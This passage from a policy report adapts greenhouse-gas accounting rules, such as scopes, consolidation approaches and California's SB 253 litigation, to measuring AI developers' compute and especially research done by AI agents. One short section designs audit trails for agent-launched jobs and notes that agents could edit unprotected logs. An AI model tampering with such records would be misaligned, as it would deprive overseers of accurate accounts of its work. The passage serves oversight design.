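A developer's research agents can also use a rival's model through an API, which lets one company's software send requests to another's. The rival runs the model, so it counts the compute in its scope 1 or 2 as external deployment. The developer counts the same compute in scope 3 as a purchased service. If the agents launch experiments on chips the developer owns or rents, the developer counts that compute in its own scope 1 or 2.

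If companies reported only scopes 1 and 2, the industry's total compute would still be correct, but the figure for automated research would be too low. When a developer's research agents run on a rival's model, the rival would report the chip-hours as ordinary customer service, perhaps without knowing what the requests were for. The definition of internal automated research covers work by a developer's "own AI systems", so a strict reading would also exclude these agents. A developer could then lower its figure by switching its agents to a rival's model. A reporting rule should therefore cover any AI system that does research for the developer, whoever trained it.

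Measuring this compute is harder than assigning it, because the developer's bill lists tokens, not chip-hours. Suppose its agents used 500 billion tokens in a month. That is 100,000 chip-hours if each of the rival's chips processes 5 million tokens an hour, but 200,000 if each processes 2.5 million. The rival knows the rate and has good reason to keep it secret, since it reveals what each answer costs to produce. The developer could report the tokens, and a regulator could get the rate from the rival in confidence.

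### A model on a cloud partner's platform

When a cloud firm runs a developer's model on its own platform and decides how many chips to give it, the compute falls in the developer's scope 3. The closest emissions category is the use of sold products, and the GHG Protocol's examples for that category include data centres and web-based software.

Leaving out the partners' platforms raises the ratio of internal to external inference that Chan and colleagues use in Metric 12, as an earlier example showed. Someone watching a trend could tolerate a constant error, but this error changes when customers move between the developer's own service and its partners' platforms, as in this hypothetical example in millions of chip-hours.

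| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal inference | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| External inference on the developer's service | 40 | 25 | 50 |
| External inference on partners' platforms | 10 | 25 | 0 |
| Ratio without partners' platforms | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Ratio with partners' platforms | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

In year 2, some customers move to the partners' platforms. The ratio that excludes those platforms rises by 60 percent, which looks like automation, although internal inference has not changed. In year 3, internal inference doubles, but the same ratio stays flat because the customers move back. The ratio that includes the partners' platforms stays flat in year 2 and rises in year 3, as internal inference does.

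To calculate the better ratio, the developer needs chip-hour figures from its partners, but they may give it only token counts or a share of the revenue. A rule could require the partners to send their figures directly to the regulator. Until such a rule exists, the developer should publish the amount of internal inference alongside the ratio. In the example, a reader who saw that amount go from 10 to 10 to 20 would not be misled by the ratio.

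Compute reports should count chip-hours only after they have run, rather than copy the emissions rule for sold products. That rule has a company count the expected lifetime emissions of the products it sold that year, so a carmaker that sells a million cars with ten-year lives counts ten years of driving at once. Under the same rule, a developer that licensed a model to a cloud firm for three years, with expected use of 10 million chip-hours a year, would immediately report 30 million chip-hours, even though most had not run yet and some might never run.

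### Customers who do their own AI research

A developer's customers may use its model for their own AI research. If a smaller AI company's agents run on the developer's service, the developer counts their inference as external deployment. The experiments that the agents launch belong in the smaller company's scope 1 or 2, because they run on chips that company owns or rents.

The experiments are at most a downstream part of the developer's scope 3, and the developer has no way to measure them. A developer that releases its model's weights for anyone to download may not even know who is running the model. The experiments are also weak evidence of automation inside the developer, so its figure for internal automated research should exclude them.

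They do matter to anyone who wants to know how much AI research is being done by AI systems across the industry. Chan and colleagues suggest building classifiers that would label the jobs on a cluster and the logs of internal agents by activity. A developer could run a similar classifier on customers' requests and report what share seemed to be AI research. This would raise privacy concerns, and the classifier would make mistakes, but a rough percentage could show whether such research was growing outside the few companies that file reports.

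### Electricity used and electricity bought

Companies with electricity contracts usually report scope 2 in two ways. The location-based method uses the average emissions of the grid where the company operates. The market-based method uses the emissions from the electricity the company has chosen to buy, as shown by contracts or certificates.

Suppose a company uses 100,000 megawatt-hours in a year on a grid that emits 0.4 tonnes per megawatt-hour. Its location-based figure is 40,000 tonnes. It also buys wind power certificates for 75,000 megawatt-hours, which count as zero emissions. For the other 25,000, it applies the residual mix, the average emission rate of electricity that nobody has claimed through a certificate. If that rate is 0.5 tonnes per megawatt-hour, the market-based figure is 12,500 tonnes. The residual mix leaves out claimed wind power so that two companies don't both take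 credit for it, which makes its rate higher than the grid average.

Companies can currently match certificates to their electricity use over a whole year, so they can cover their use at night with solar power from the middle of the day. GHG Protocol proposed that large companies match their purchases to their use hour by hour, and that the power come from somewhere that could plausibly deliver it to them.

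The consultation on these changes ran from October 2025 to January 2026 and received 1,072 responses. GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Summary* (2026) reports that 909 respondents rated hourly matching; 22 percent supported it and 70 percent gave it little or no support. Opposition was 82 percent among companies, which supplied nearly half of the ratings. Non-profit groups were split, with 49 percent in favour and 45 percent against.

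Among supporters, 96 percent said hourly matching would better reflect how grids work. The standard example is a company that claims to use solar power at night. Among opponents, 87 percent worried that the rule would discourage companies from buying clean power voluntarily, 86 percent objected to the cost and administrative work, and 71 percent doubted that the rule would make the figures meaningfully more accurate.

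In July 2026, GHG Protocol's standards board asked for further work on several market-based approaches, according to GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary* (2026). The trade publication Trellis reported that the technical working group would meet again in September to reconcile the comments. The board has therefore not decided whether to adopt hourly matching. GHG Protocol is also developing a format in which companies report physical emissions, contract-based emissions and the effects of their climate projects in separate statements. It tells companies that want to start early not to subtract the figures in one statement from those in another.

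### Chips used and capacity contracted

The nearest parallel for compute is the difference between the chip-hours a developer's jobs used and the chip-hours its contracts entitled it to. The parallel is inexact because both electricity methods start from the same metered consumption and differ only in the emissions they assign to each unit, whereas contracted chip-hours include hours that nobody used. This is another reason to report idle hours separately from the hours used, in line with the separate statements that GHG Protocol is planning.

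A compute rule should also prevent developers from choosing which contract their research counts against. Suppose a developer rents one cluster in a country that requires compute reports and another in a country that does not. Given the choice, it could assign all its research to the unreported cluster, wherever it ran, much as a company assigns solar power to the electricity it uses at night. The report should assign research to the chips that ran it, as recorded in the job logs.

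The dispute over hourly matching also shows why the length of the reporting period matters. Suppose a government capped a developer's automated research at 12 million chip-hours a year, expecting about 1 million a month. The developer could use 400,000 chip-hours in each of the first eleven months and 7.6 million in December. It would meet the cap even though its agents did almost two-thirds of the year's research in one month. Monthly reports would show this, and they should cost a developer much less than hourly matching costs an electricity customer. Chan and colleagues think frontier companies probably already track compute closely to manage costs and plan infrastructure, whereas many electricity customers lack hourly meter data and can't buy hourly certificates.

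### The scope 3 threshold

The 2004 Corporate Standard requires companies to report scopes 1 and 2 but makes scope 3 optional. Companies must report scope 3 if they follow the separate Scope 3 Standard or are covered by one of several newer disclosure rules, including California's.

The December 2025 draft from GHG Protocol would make scope 3 reporting compulsory in the Corporate Standard too. A company would have to report at least 99 percent of its scope 1 emissions, at least 99 percent of its scope 2 emissions, and at least 95 percent of its required scope 3 emissions, which are those inside each category's minimum boundary. It could choose which sources to leave out and use any method to estimate their emissions, but it would have to disclose and justify the exclusions. GHG Protocol set stricter thresholds for scopes 1 and 2 because companies have better data for them.

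The emissions scopes would work badly for compute if a legislator copied them unchanged. Suppose a developer directs 100 million chip-hours in a year, 90 million of them on cloud services, and its research agents use 4 million of those 90 million. With cloud services in scope 3, a developer following the 2004 text could report only its own 10 million chip-hours. Under the draft's threshold, it could leave out 5 percent of the 90 million, or 4.5 million, which is enough to omit all of the automated research. The draft recommends, but does not require, that companies include relevant emissions even when they fall below the threshold.

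The threshold is looser because a manufacturer may know little about its suppliers' emissions. That reason doesn't apply to rented chips, since a developer has the same job logs whether it owns the chips or rents them. This is another argument for putting rented compute in scope 2.

Moving it there would solve only part of the problem. With a 1 percent threshold for each of scopes 1 and 2, the developer could still leave out 1 million chip-hours. Up to 900,000 of those could come from its rented chips, which is equal to more than a fifth of the 4 million chip-hours it uses for automated research. The threshold should instead apply to each purpose separately, so that the developer could leave out at most 40,000 research chip-hours. Some allowance is sensible, because a forgotten test job should not put a developer in breach of the reporting rules. GHG Protocol points out that if companies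 had to report 100 percent, an auditor who found a single missing source, however small, would have to conclude that the company had broken the standard.

Some compute would remain in scope 3 under any version, and experience with emissions suggests the figures for it would be hard to compare. Two companies in the same industry can report different scope 3 totals even if their operations are similar, according to Sustainability Online's *Why corporate definitions of Scope 3 emissions differ* (2026). The GHG Management Institute, which trains people in emissions accounting, argues that the current corporate standards do not produce comparable totals or set a clear test of completeness, and it wants a narrower boundary for indirect emissions.

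A narrow boundary would suit compute as well. Developers could report the inference they buy for research, the compute that contractors use to make their training data, and the inference on partners' platforms, without tracing everything their suppliers and customers do. They should report each separately, because a single scope 3 total would mix compute that advances the developer's research with compute that only serves customers.

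### When double counting does harm

Whether double counting matters depends on how people use the figures. GHG Protocol's *Scope 3 Frequently Asked Questions* accepts double counting between companies when they use the figures to inform stakeholders or track progress towards their own targets. It warns against double counting when someone adds up emissions for a region, or when a reduction earns credits or has a monetary value. Companies should agree by contract who owns such a reduction.

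Someone tracking one developer's compute over time can mostly ignore overlaps. If the developer's scope 2 rises from 5 million to 10 million chip-hours, it has doubled, even if a cloud firm lists the same chip-hours in its scope 3. The overlap also lets an auditor compare the two entries. A change of method would distort the trend, for example if the developer moved contractors' compute from scope 2 to scope 3 halfway through the year.

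Double counting matters more for totals and caps. Suppose developer A directs 30 million chip-hours and developer B directs 50 million, of which 10 million serve A's research agents through an API. Together they use 80 million. If A added the 10 million from its scope 3, the total would be 90 million, and the two companies would appear to exceed a joint cap of 85 million. A cap on total compute should therefore use only scopes 1 and 2. A national total also requires each company to report where its chips are, because a developer's scope 2 may include clusters abroad.

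A cap on automated research, by contrast, would have to include the inference that a developer buys for research. Suppose the limit is 8 million chip-hours per developer, and A's agents use 5 million on chips that A owns or rents, in addition to the 10 million they use through B. If A reported only scopes 1 and 2, it would report 5 million and comply, although its agents had used 15 million. Adding the inference A buys would not count any chip-hours twice, because B reports them as external deployment and not as its own research.

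Gaps are harder to repair than overlaps. If A names B as the supplier of the 10 million chip-hours and B names A as the customer, a regulator can match the entries and count the chip-hours once. If A leaves the purchase out and B reports only a combined figure for all its customers, the regulator has no entry to match and no sign that any of B's compute went to AI research.

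## What emissions reporting shows about boundary choice

Companies have set reporting boundaries under the GHG Protocol for more than twenty years, and researchers have followed some polluting plants as their owners sold them. Compute reporting has no such history, so the emissions record is the best available evidence of how developers might respond to a boundary rule.

### What companies choose

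CDP asks companies that disclose emissions through its system which consolidation approach they used. Operational control is by far the most common answer, and only 2 percent of companies answer equity share.

Many companies probably choose operational control for convenience, because they usually have the fuel bills and meter readings for the sites they run. The choice doesn't show whether a company wanted a low total, because operational control tends to raise the total of a company that leases many buildings and lower the total of one that owns large stakes in ventures run by others.

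The choice of approach makes no difference to a retailer that owns and runs all its shops, but it matters a great deal to oil companies, which share many of their fields with partners. BP and ExxonMobil have published emissions figures on both an operated and an equity basis. For AI developers, leases matter more than joint ventures because, as the National Law Review points out, the approach can determine which scope an operating lease's emissions fall in.

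Suppose a developer's offices emit 1,000 tonnes a year. The developer also has an operating lease on a data hall and buys the hall's electricity, which causes another 40,000 tonnes. Under operational control, its scopes 1 and 2 total 41,000 tonnes. Under equity share, they could total 1,000, with the other 40,000 in scope 3. A reader would then need to see scope 3 to find the data hall's emissions.

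### Selling a plant and outsourcing its work

*Sustainability or Greenwashing* (Duchin, Gao and Xu, 2025) studies sales of polluting US plants. Industrial plants above a certain size report their toxic releases to the Environmental Protection Agency every year, whoever owns them, so the researchers could compare a plant's pollution before and after a sale. Companies under environmental pressure sold polluting plants to companies under less pressure, and the buyers often had supply contracts or joint ventures with the sellers. Pollution did not decline after the sales, but the sellers got better environmental ratings and lower compliance costs.

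If a company's plants release 200 tonnes of toxic chemicals and it sells one that releases 50, the company's total falls by 25 percent, even though the plants together still release 200 tonnes.

The sellers may have had more innocent reasons. An old plant may be both dirty and unprofitable, and pressure from customers or regulators may make it more expensive for one owner to run than for another. The study doesn't prove that the sellers meant to mislead anyone, and it could have missed a small decline in pollution. But a boundary rule has to work whatever the seller's motive, and here the seller's total could fall even if pollution didn't.

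The evidence on outsourcing is less direct. In *Offshoring Pollution While Offshoring Production?* (2017), Li and Zhou compared the toxic releases of US plants with their parent companies' imports. Plants released less when the parent imported more from low-wage countries, and those imports tended to come from more polluting industries. Cheap labour could explain much of this, since moving production abroad only to save on wages would produce the same pattern. However, the link was stronger in counties that put more environmental pressure on plants, which suggests that pollution played some part in the decision to move production.

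*Exporting Pollution* (Ben-David, Jang and colleagues, 2021) uses the greenhouse gas emissions that 1,970 large public companies reported to CDP, country by country, for 2008 to 2015. Companies based in countries with strict environmental policies released more of their emissions in countries with weaker policies. Their worldwide emissions were still lower, so strict policies at home seem to have cut some emissions and moved others abroad.

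The researchers could see both effects because the companies reported emissions from operations in many countries. Emissions stay inside the boundary when a company moves work from one subsidiary to another, but they leave scopes 1 and 2 when it sells the subsidiary or buys the same goods from a supplier.

The GHG Protocol partly remedies this by requiring companies to recalculate past emissions. If a company sells a plant and the change is significant, it has to remove the plant's emissions from its base year, the earlier year against which it measures progress. In the example above, the company would compare 150 tonnes with 150 and could claim no reduction. The same rule covers outsourced work unless the company already reports the emissions from that work as indirect.

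Recalculating the earlier year's figure removes a misleading trend, but the total still omits the compute that the boundary excludes. In the earlier example, a developer turned a lease into a cloud service, and its figure under the balance-sheet rule fell from 7.2 million chip-hours to zero. If the developer recalculated, it would report zero for both years. Readers wouldn't mistake the change for a slowdown in automated research, but they also wouldn't learn that the research existed.

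### Who reports under California's SB 253

California has come closest to testing a boundary rule on AI developers. Its SB 253, signed in 2023, requires large companies to report scope 1 and 2 emissions every year and was due to add scope 3 in 2027. The first reports were due on 10 November 2026. A federal appeals court estimated that the law covers about 1,971 companies, according to the Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026), while Marketplace's *California attempts to track AI's carbon emissions* (2026) puts the number at about 2,500.

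The California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state's air quality regulator, wrote the detailed rules. WilmerHale's *Climate Disclosure Update* (2026) reports that they took effect on 12 October. The July text, CARB's *California Climate Disclosures* (2026), defines a reporting entity as a business formed under US law that does business in California and had more than $1 billion in revenue in each of its two previous fiscal years.

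This last detail could matter for young AI companies. A developer whose revenue grew from $600 million in 2024 to $5 billion in 2025 would not have to report in 2026. Anthropic has said that its annualised revenue was about $1 billion at the start of 2025, after a year of fast growth, so its actual revenue for 2024 was almost certainly lower. Marketplace counts the big AI companies among those the law covers, but under the July wording Anthropic may not have had to report in the first year. OpenAI, with 2024 revenue of several billion dollars, would not have had this exemption.

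CARB defines a parent as a business that owns or controls another through a "direct corporate association". An earlier draft listed the signs of such an association, most of which required more than 50 percent of something, such as the other company's shares, votes or directors. The July text refers instead to CARB's carbon market rules. According to the law firm Davis Polk (2026), CARB left out indirect associations and control through shared contractors or employees. A cloud firm therefore does not become a developer's parent or subsidiary by running the developer's cluster.

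The vehicle that owns some of Anthropic's chips would not be Anthropic's subsidiary through share ownership either, because Atlas SP provided the equity. Its rent alone might put it over the revenue threshold, and it would then have to report if it did business in California. But it would probably have few scope 2 emissions to report, since a company that only owns and leases out chips doesn't have to buy the electricity they use.

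CARB tests revenue and business in California separately for each legal entity, but it lets a parent file one report for the group. Together, these rules could leave a subsidiary's emissions unreported. Suppose a developer puts its research into a subsidiary that sells only to the parent. Sales between companies in the same combined tax group don't count as revenue, so the subsidiary falls below the threshold. CARB then receives its emissions data only if the parent's boundary includes the subsidiary. Under financial control, the parent would count a wholly owned subsidiary, but the July text defines scope 1 only as covering sources a reporting entity "owns or directly controls". A parent could argue that its subsidiary owns and runs the equipment.

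For compute, the threshold should apply to the whole group, so that moving a research team into a new company doesn't affect whether the group must report. The rule should also account for legal form. SB 253 exempts non-profits and businesses formed abroad, although a US parent must count its own sources wherever they are. The non-profit OpenAI Foundation would therefore be exempt, but the company it controls would not. California could get data on DeepMind's London company only through a US parent's report.

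### A first year without boundaries

The first reports could contain very little. CARB's *California Corporate Greenhouse Gas Reporting* (2026), guidance issued in September, allowed a company to send an existing annual report, figures it had given to another programme, or a completed CARB template. A company that was not collecting emissions data by 5 December 2024, and had no plans to, could send a letter saying so. CARB accepted reports without assurance, although the law calls for limited assurance, a fairly light check, from 2026.

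CARB encouraged companies to describe their organizational boundaries but did not require it. Its optional draft template has a section on the inventory boundary (CARB, 2025) and would accept equity share, financial control or operational control (Farella Braun + Martel, *CARB releases draft SB 253 reporting template*).

So the developer with the leased data hall could have reported either 41,000 tonnes or 1,000 tonnes without giving a reason. Leniency was defensible because thousands of companies had to report under rules that took effect four weeks before the deadline. A compute rule would cover far fewer companies, so it could reasonably require them to state their boundary from the start, even if it delayed assurance for a year.

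CARB's plan for 2027 is stricter. Davis Polk reports that companies would have to disclose their consolidation approach and explain any change of method. They would have to recalculate the affected years if changes in structure, methods or data altered base-year emissions by more than 5 percent in total. They would also need limited assurance on scope 1 and 2 emissions. But CARB would still let them choose between equity share and control.

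CARB also said that later changes to the GHG Protocol would not automatically apply in California, because the state has to give notice and take comments before it changes a regulation. If the GHG Protocol drops equity share in 2028, a company could still use it in its California report until CARB amends the rules.

### The Ninth Circuit's ruling

On 9 November 2026, the day before the deadline, the federal appeals court for the western United States ruled on a challenge to SB 253 by the US Chamber of Commerce and other business groups. They argued that the law violated the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech. A divided panel let scope 1 and 2 reporting continue but found the scope 3 requirement probably unconstitutional.

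The Ninth Circuit treated the scopes differently because of whose conduct they cover. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) quotes the court's view that scopes 1 and 2 concern facts about companies' "own operations" and bear on investors' decisions. The court therefore treated them as commercial speech, which the government can regulate more easily. It applied strict scrutiny to scope 3 because that scope concerns "diffuse third-party conduct in the value chain". Strict scrutiny requires a compelling government interest and a rule drawn narrowly to serve it.

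To report scope 3 emissions, a company has to collect figures from its suppliers or rely on estimates such as industry averages. According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), the court also found that neither was accurate enough to justify the burden when the state could encourage voluntary reports or make its own estimates.

The court also accepted evidence that mandatory scope 1 and 2 reporting cuts emissions by about 7 to 8 percent, but it had seen no relevant evidence of cuts from scope 3 reporting. Independent studies have found similar effects. Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues (2021) compared listed UK companies, which had to disclose emissions from 2013, with similar European companies, and found that the UK companies cut their emissions by about 8 percent more. Tomar (2023) found that emissions at US facilities fell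 by 7.9 percent after the government began publishing them. Tomar's result is especially useful here because a facility can't lower its reported emissions by changing owners, though it can by producing less.

The ruling decided only what the state could enforce while the case continues, and either side could ask for a rehearing. The district court still has to decide whether the rest of SB 253 can stand without scope 3. If it can't, the whole law could be blocked, including the requirement under which companies have just filed reports. Anyone drafting a compute law should state in the statute that the rules on a developer's own computing jobs survive if a court strikes down the rules on its suppliers. CARB's regulation has a severability clause, but a clause in a regulation can't settle whether the rest of the statute survives.

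### What is left for a developer that rents

Before the ruling, CARB preferred to begin scope 3 reporting in 2027 with five categories, including purchased goods and services but not leased assets. The table applies that plan to the hypothetical data hall and its 40,000 tonnes a year. It also shows the case where the developer buys a cloud service instead of leasing the hall.

| Contract and approach | Place in the developer's inventory | CARB's plan for 2027 | After the ruling |
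|---|---|---|---|
| Operating lease, operational control | Scope 2 | Required | Required |
| Operating lease, equity share | Scope 3, leased assets | Optional | Optional |
| Cloud service, any approach | Scope 3, purchased services | Required | Not enforceable for now |

A developer that rents most of its compute as a cloud service could now comply with SB 253 by reporting little more than the emissions from its offices. Large cloud firms would still report the emissions from most of the electricity, but their totals would not identify the developer.

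The middle row shows that, regardless of the court and even under CARB's original plan, a developer could have made reporting the data hall's emissions optional by choosing equity share. When a law makes one scope compulsory and another optional, the choice of approach determines whether some emissions must be reported. The same choice looks harmless in a voluntary standard that asks for all the scopes.

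A compute rule that left rented chips in scope 3 would have the same gap, and in the western states it might face the same constitutional challenge. The workload test is less exposed to both problems, because a developer's jobs are its own operations wherever they run, and the developer has its own logs of them. The court's objections would apply more strongly to reporting the compute of data contractors or of partners that host the developer's models, because other companies hold those records.

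The ruling does not guarantee that a compute rule would survive a legal challenge. The court compared emissions figures to "product warnings in capital markets" and reasoned in part that investors use them. Automated research may well interest investors, but a government that wanted compute figures for safety reasons would have to defend a different purpose. A confidential report to a regulator would also raise questions that a case about public disclosure does not settle.

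The same ruling found a second California law, SB 261, probably unconstitutional in full. The law requires companies to describe their climate-related financial risks, and the court objected to making them offer predictions and value judgements on a contested subject. On that reasoning, requiring a developer to report chip-hours is easier to defend than requiring its opinion of how close it is to automating its research. Deciding what counts as "automated research" takes some judgement, so the rule should define the term by facts that a log can record, such as whether an AI agent launched the job.

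### What AI developers have disclosed

Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic Face Climate Questions Ahead of Potential IPOs* (2026) reported in August that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had disclosed its greenhouse gas emissions or published a sustainability report. Neither company had therefore publicly chosen a consolidation approach, so outsiders could not tell how either would account for emissions from rented data centres.

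The November deadline has not visibly changed this. Marketplace's story, published six days later, mentioned no filing from either company. OpenAI could have sent CARB a figure, or a letter if it had not been collecting data in December 2024. Anthropic may have been exempt.

Google and Meta have reported emissions for years, and both have used the operational control approach, under which scopes 1 and 2 cover the data centres they run. For Google, these include sites where cloud customers such as Anthropic run jobs. Eric Masanet, a researcher at the University of California, Santa Barbara who studies AI's emissions, told Marketplace that few if any technology companies' reports list AI separately. Google's totals therefore can't show how much compute Google DeepMind uses.

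SpaceX did not regularly publish emissions reports as a private company, and any SB 253 filing it made is absent from coverage of the first reports. A company-wide figure would be hard to interpret anyway, because it would combine rocket launches and factories with the data centres.

Emissions from a rented data centre can fall into different scopes, as at the first Colossus site, where xAI installed gas turbines to supply some of the power. If SpaceX controls the turbines, it counts their emissions in scope 1, even though Anthropic now has the use of the site. Anthropic would count the same emissions in scope 3 if it treats the arrangement as a cloud service, and California can't currently require that figure. If Anthropic leased the site and bought the power, it would count them in scope 2.

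### What carries over to compute

Some of this evidence depends on features of emissions that compute lacks. A company almost always wants its emissions to look low, but an AI developer might want to show a low compute figure to a regulator worried about automation and a high one to investors who see compute as a sign of strength. The developer could therefore choose a boundary that understates or overstates its compute, and a rule designed only to catch underreporting would miss the overstatement.

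A sold factory usually keeps making the same product, so its pollution can continue unchanged, whereas a compute cluster can switch to different work as soon as a new customer takes over. If a developer gives up 10,000 chips and a bank rents them, the developer's research compute may really fall. If the developer instead sells the chips and rents them back, its agents can keep working as before. The second case most resembles the plant sales, particularly since many of the plants' buyers already did business with the sellers.

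Compute is also likely to be easier than pollution to move across a reporting boundary. A developer and its cloud firm can rewrite a contract without moving any chips, whereas selling a factory takes a willing buyer and often months of negotiation.

Duchin, Gao and Xu used records that follow individual plants, but no public register follows AI clusters in the same way. A regulator could create one by giving every large cluster a permanent identifier and requiring developers to report their jobs by cluster. It could then see whether a fall in one developer's figure came with a change of owner, a change of tenant or an actual change in the work. In the sale and leaseback, the owner's name would change, but the register would still show the developer's agents using the same 7.2 million chip-hours a month.

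## Counting by use, and the entity rules in AI law

A register of clusters would show where each job ran, but a reporting rule must also assign the job to a company. The workload test amounts to use-based counting, which assigns each job to whoever decided to run it, regardless of who owns the chips or where they are.

### What the rule counts

Under use-based counting, a developer's compute for a month is:

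developer's compute = sum over the jobs it directed of (number of chips × hours run)

A developer directs a job if the developer, or someone acting for it, decided to run the job and could have stopped it. The company that runs a model service and decides how many chips to give it directs the work of answering customers' requests. Internal automated research is the part of total compute used for AI research jobs that AI systems carried out, designed or launched for the developer.

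Leases, shareholdings and prices do not affect the result. The type of chip does matter, because a new chip may do several times as much work in an hour as an old one. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) include a formula that turns chip time into operations:

operations = number of chips × seconds of use × peak operations per second × utilisation

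Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that the chips achieve on average. Suppose the 10,000 chips in the investor's cluster each have a peak of 10^15 operations per second and average 40 percent of it. They perform about 1.04 × 10^25 operations in 30 days. The formula uses the number of chips used, so a developer gets the same answer whether it owns or rents them.

### Joint projects, contractors and agents

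Suppose developers A and B share the cluster for a month. A starts jobs that use 4 million chip-hours, B starts jobs that use 2.2 million, and a joint team starts a training run that uses the remaining 1 million. Only the joint run is hard to assign. A written agreement could divide it, but the rule also needs a default for partners without one. The Commission's guidelines contain a usable default. When a consortium has a model developed and puts it on the market, the coordinator is usually the "provider", the party with the legal duties. If the coordinator reported the whole run, the industry total would be correct, but the coordinator's own research would look larger than it was, so its report should mark the run as joint.

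The earlier test for contractors who supply training data also works for contractors who do research. The developer should count the chip-hours for a contractor's research if the developer set the goal and the budget and could have stopped the work, even if the contractor chose each experiment. Otherwise, the developer could hand its research agents to the contractor and report none of their chip-hours.

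Agents complicate the count because the jobs they launch can launch further jobs. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes internal systems in which one AI system calls others, modifies code they depend on and starts training runs. The paper argues that it is hard to say where such a system begins and ends. Use-based counting avoids that problem by counting jobs instead of systems, but it needs a record of which job started which.

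Suppose a researcher starts a coordinating agent that uses 10 chip-hours. It starts 5 research agents that use 20 each, and each of those launches 4 experiments that use 50 each. The total is 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,110 chip-hours. If each agent's entry also included everything launched beneath it, the entries would add up to 3,210. Each entry should therefore cover only the job's own chip-hours and identify the job that started it. An auditor could then trace any job back to the company that started the first agent. If a bank's agent runs on a developer's model and launches jobs on the bank's chips, the auditor would trace those jobs to the bank.

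The scheduling software should keep these records where agents cannot edit them. The records should show both who designed each experiment and who launched it. If only the launch counted, an agent could design 200 experiments, an employee could approve them all with one click, and the developer could report no automated research.

### Seven principles for counting compute

Several laws apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of compute, so regulators and companies have already had to decide what goes into a model's total. They have paid less attention to whose compute it is. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, propose seven principles for such standards:

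1. Count all the technical costs and compute that a developer spends on developing a model.
2. Leave out what other people spent on open resources that the developer obtained for free.
3. Let developers leave out work whose only purpose is to reduce risks to society, provided it does not make the model more capable.
4. Accept reasonable estimates where exact figures are impractical.
5. Require itemised reports that an auditor can check.
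6. Set separate thresholds for cost and for compute.
7. Update the thresholds and standards regularly.

The first principle is the most important because a narrow count invites manipulation. Casper and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose developer reported direct costs of less than $6 million. That figure left out the cost of training DeepSeek-R1, a more powerful model whose outputs helped train V3. Under the first principle, a developer would also count abandoned training runs and the versions it compared before choosing one.

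The sixth principle concerns services that a developer buys from others. A developer that sends requests to a rival's model knows the price but may not know how much compute they use. A developer could stay under a compute threshold by using data written by people, which is expensive but uses no compute, or under a cost threshold by using data written by machines, which is cheap but uses a great deal. It would have more trouble staying under both thresholds.

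On ownership, the principles come close to counting by use. Casper and colleagues would count what a developer spends through its "activities, purchases, and partnerships", which would cover rented chips. They also let one "developer" include several legal entities in a formal partnership, so that two companies can't each do half of a model's training and both stay under the threshold.

The principles do not explain how formal a partnership must be for the partners to count as one developer. For example, Amazon supplies Anthropic with chips under a long contract and owns part of the company, but readers could disagree about whether the two are one developer. The principles also give no rule for a subsidiary that works for its parent without a contract, or for dividing a compute total between partners.

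The principles are a poor fit for automated research for two reasons. First, they count compute by model, but research may serve several models or none, and Casper and colleagues acknowledge that basic research is a grey area. Second, they exempt safety work. This makes sense for a threshold, because a developer should not face stricter rules for testing its model more carefully, but in a measure of automation it would leave out the safety research that agents do.

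### The industry's narrower count

The May 2024 *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI companies, recommends leaving discarded versions and branches of a model out of the compute total, because the final model does not explicitly include information from them. It also leaves out recomputation, in which a developer repeats calculations to save memory. Developers could use approximations that change the total by less than 5 percent. If several variants of one model passed a threshold, the developer would report only the best one in a given period, such as six months.

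Casper and colleagues argue that these exclusions would let developers omit large parts of their work. The brief does not cover ownership, affiliates, contractors or rented chips. It refers throughout to "model developers" without defining the term.

Leaving out discarded branches would be a serious mistake when counting compute for automated research. Suppose a developer's agents try 50 ways of training a model, using 20,000 chip-hours on each, and the developer uses the best one in a final run of 2 million chip-hours. Casper and colleagues would count all 3 million chip-hours, while the Frontier Model Forum would count about 2 million, omitting almost all of the million the agents used for research.

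The Commission also lets developers leave out compute that improves a model "only through lessons learnt by humans", such as exploratory research projects that lead to more efficient training. But if an AI agent studies the 50 results and writes the final training recipe itself, no human has learnt the lesson, and the exception may not apply. The trials would then count under the general rule, which includes "all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities". The Commission may not have intended this, and a developer could point to its example of exploratory research to argue that the exception still applies.

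The table compares the three standards on the points that matter most here.

| | Casper and colleagues | Frontier Model Forum | European Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed experiments and discarded branches | Count | Leave out discarded branches | May leave out if only people learnt from them |
| Training a teacher model | Count | No specific rule | May leave out |
| Safety testing | May leave out | No specific rule | May leave out |
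| Accuracy | Reasonable estimates | Approximations under 5 percent | Within 30 percent |
| Several companies | Formal partners can be one developer | No rule | Work on a provider's behalf counts as the provider's |

A 30 percent margin is generous for an estimate a company makes before training ends, but it would be too wide for research compute. On a total of 3 million chip-hours, an honest estimate could be off by 900,000 chip-hours, nearly as much as the agents used for all 50 trials.

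### Affiliates and control in three state laws

California's law has applied since January 2026, and the laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. None of them requires companies to report how much compute they use for research, but all three define which companies have duties.

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) defines a frontier developer as a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model", meaning a broadly capable model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The person must have "used", or intend to use, enough computing power to meet that threshold. New York's RAISE Act, as amended by the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), has the same wording, and SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, is very similar. In effect,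 all three attribute training compute to whoever uses it. A developer that trained a model on the investor's cluster would need almost ten months to pass the threshold, and renting the chips would not exempt it. The cloud firm would not become a frontier developer by housing them.

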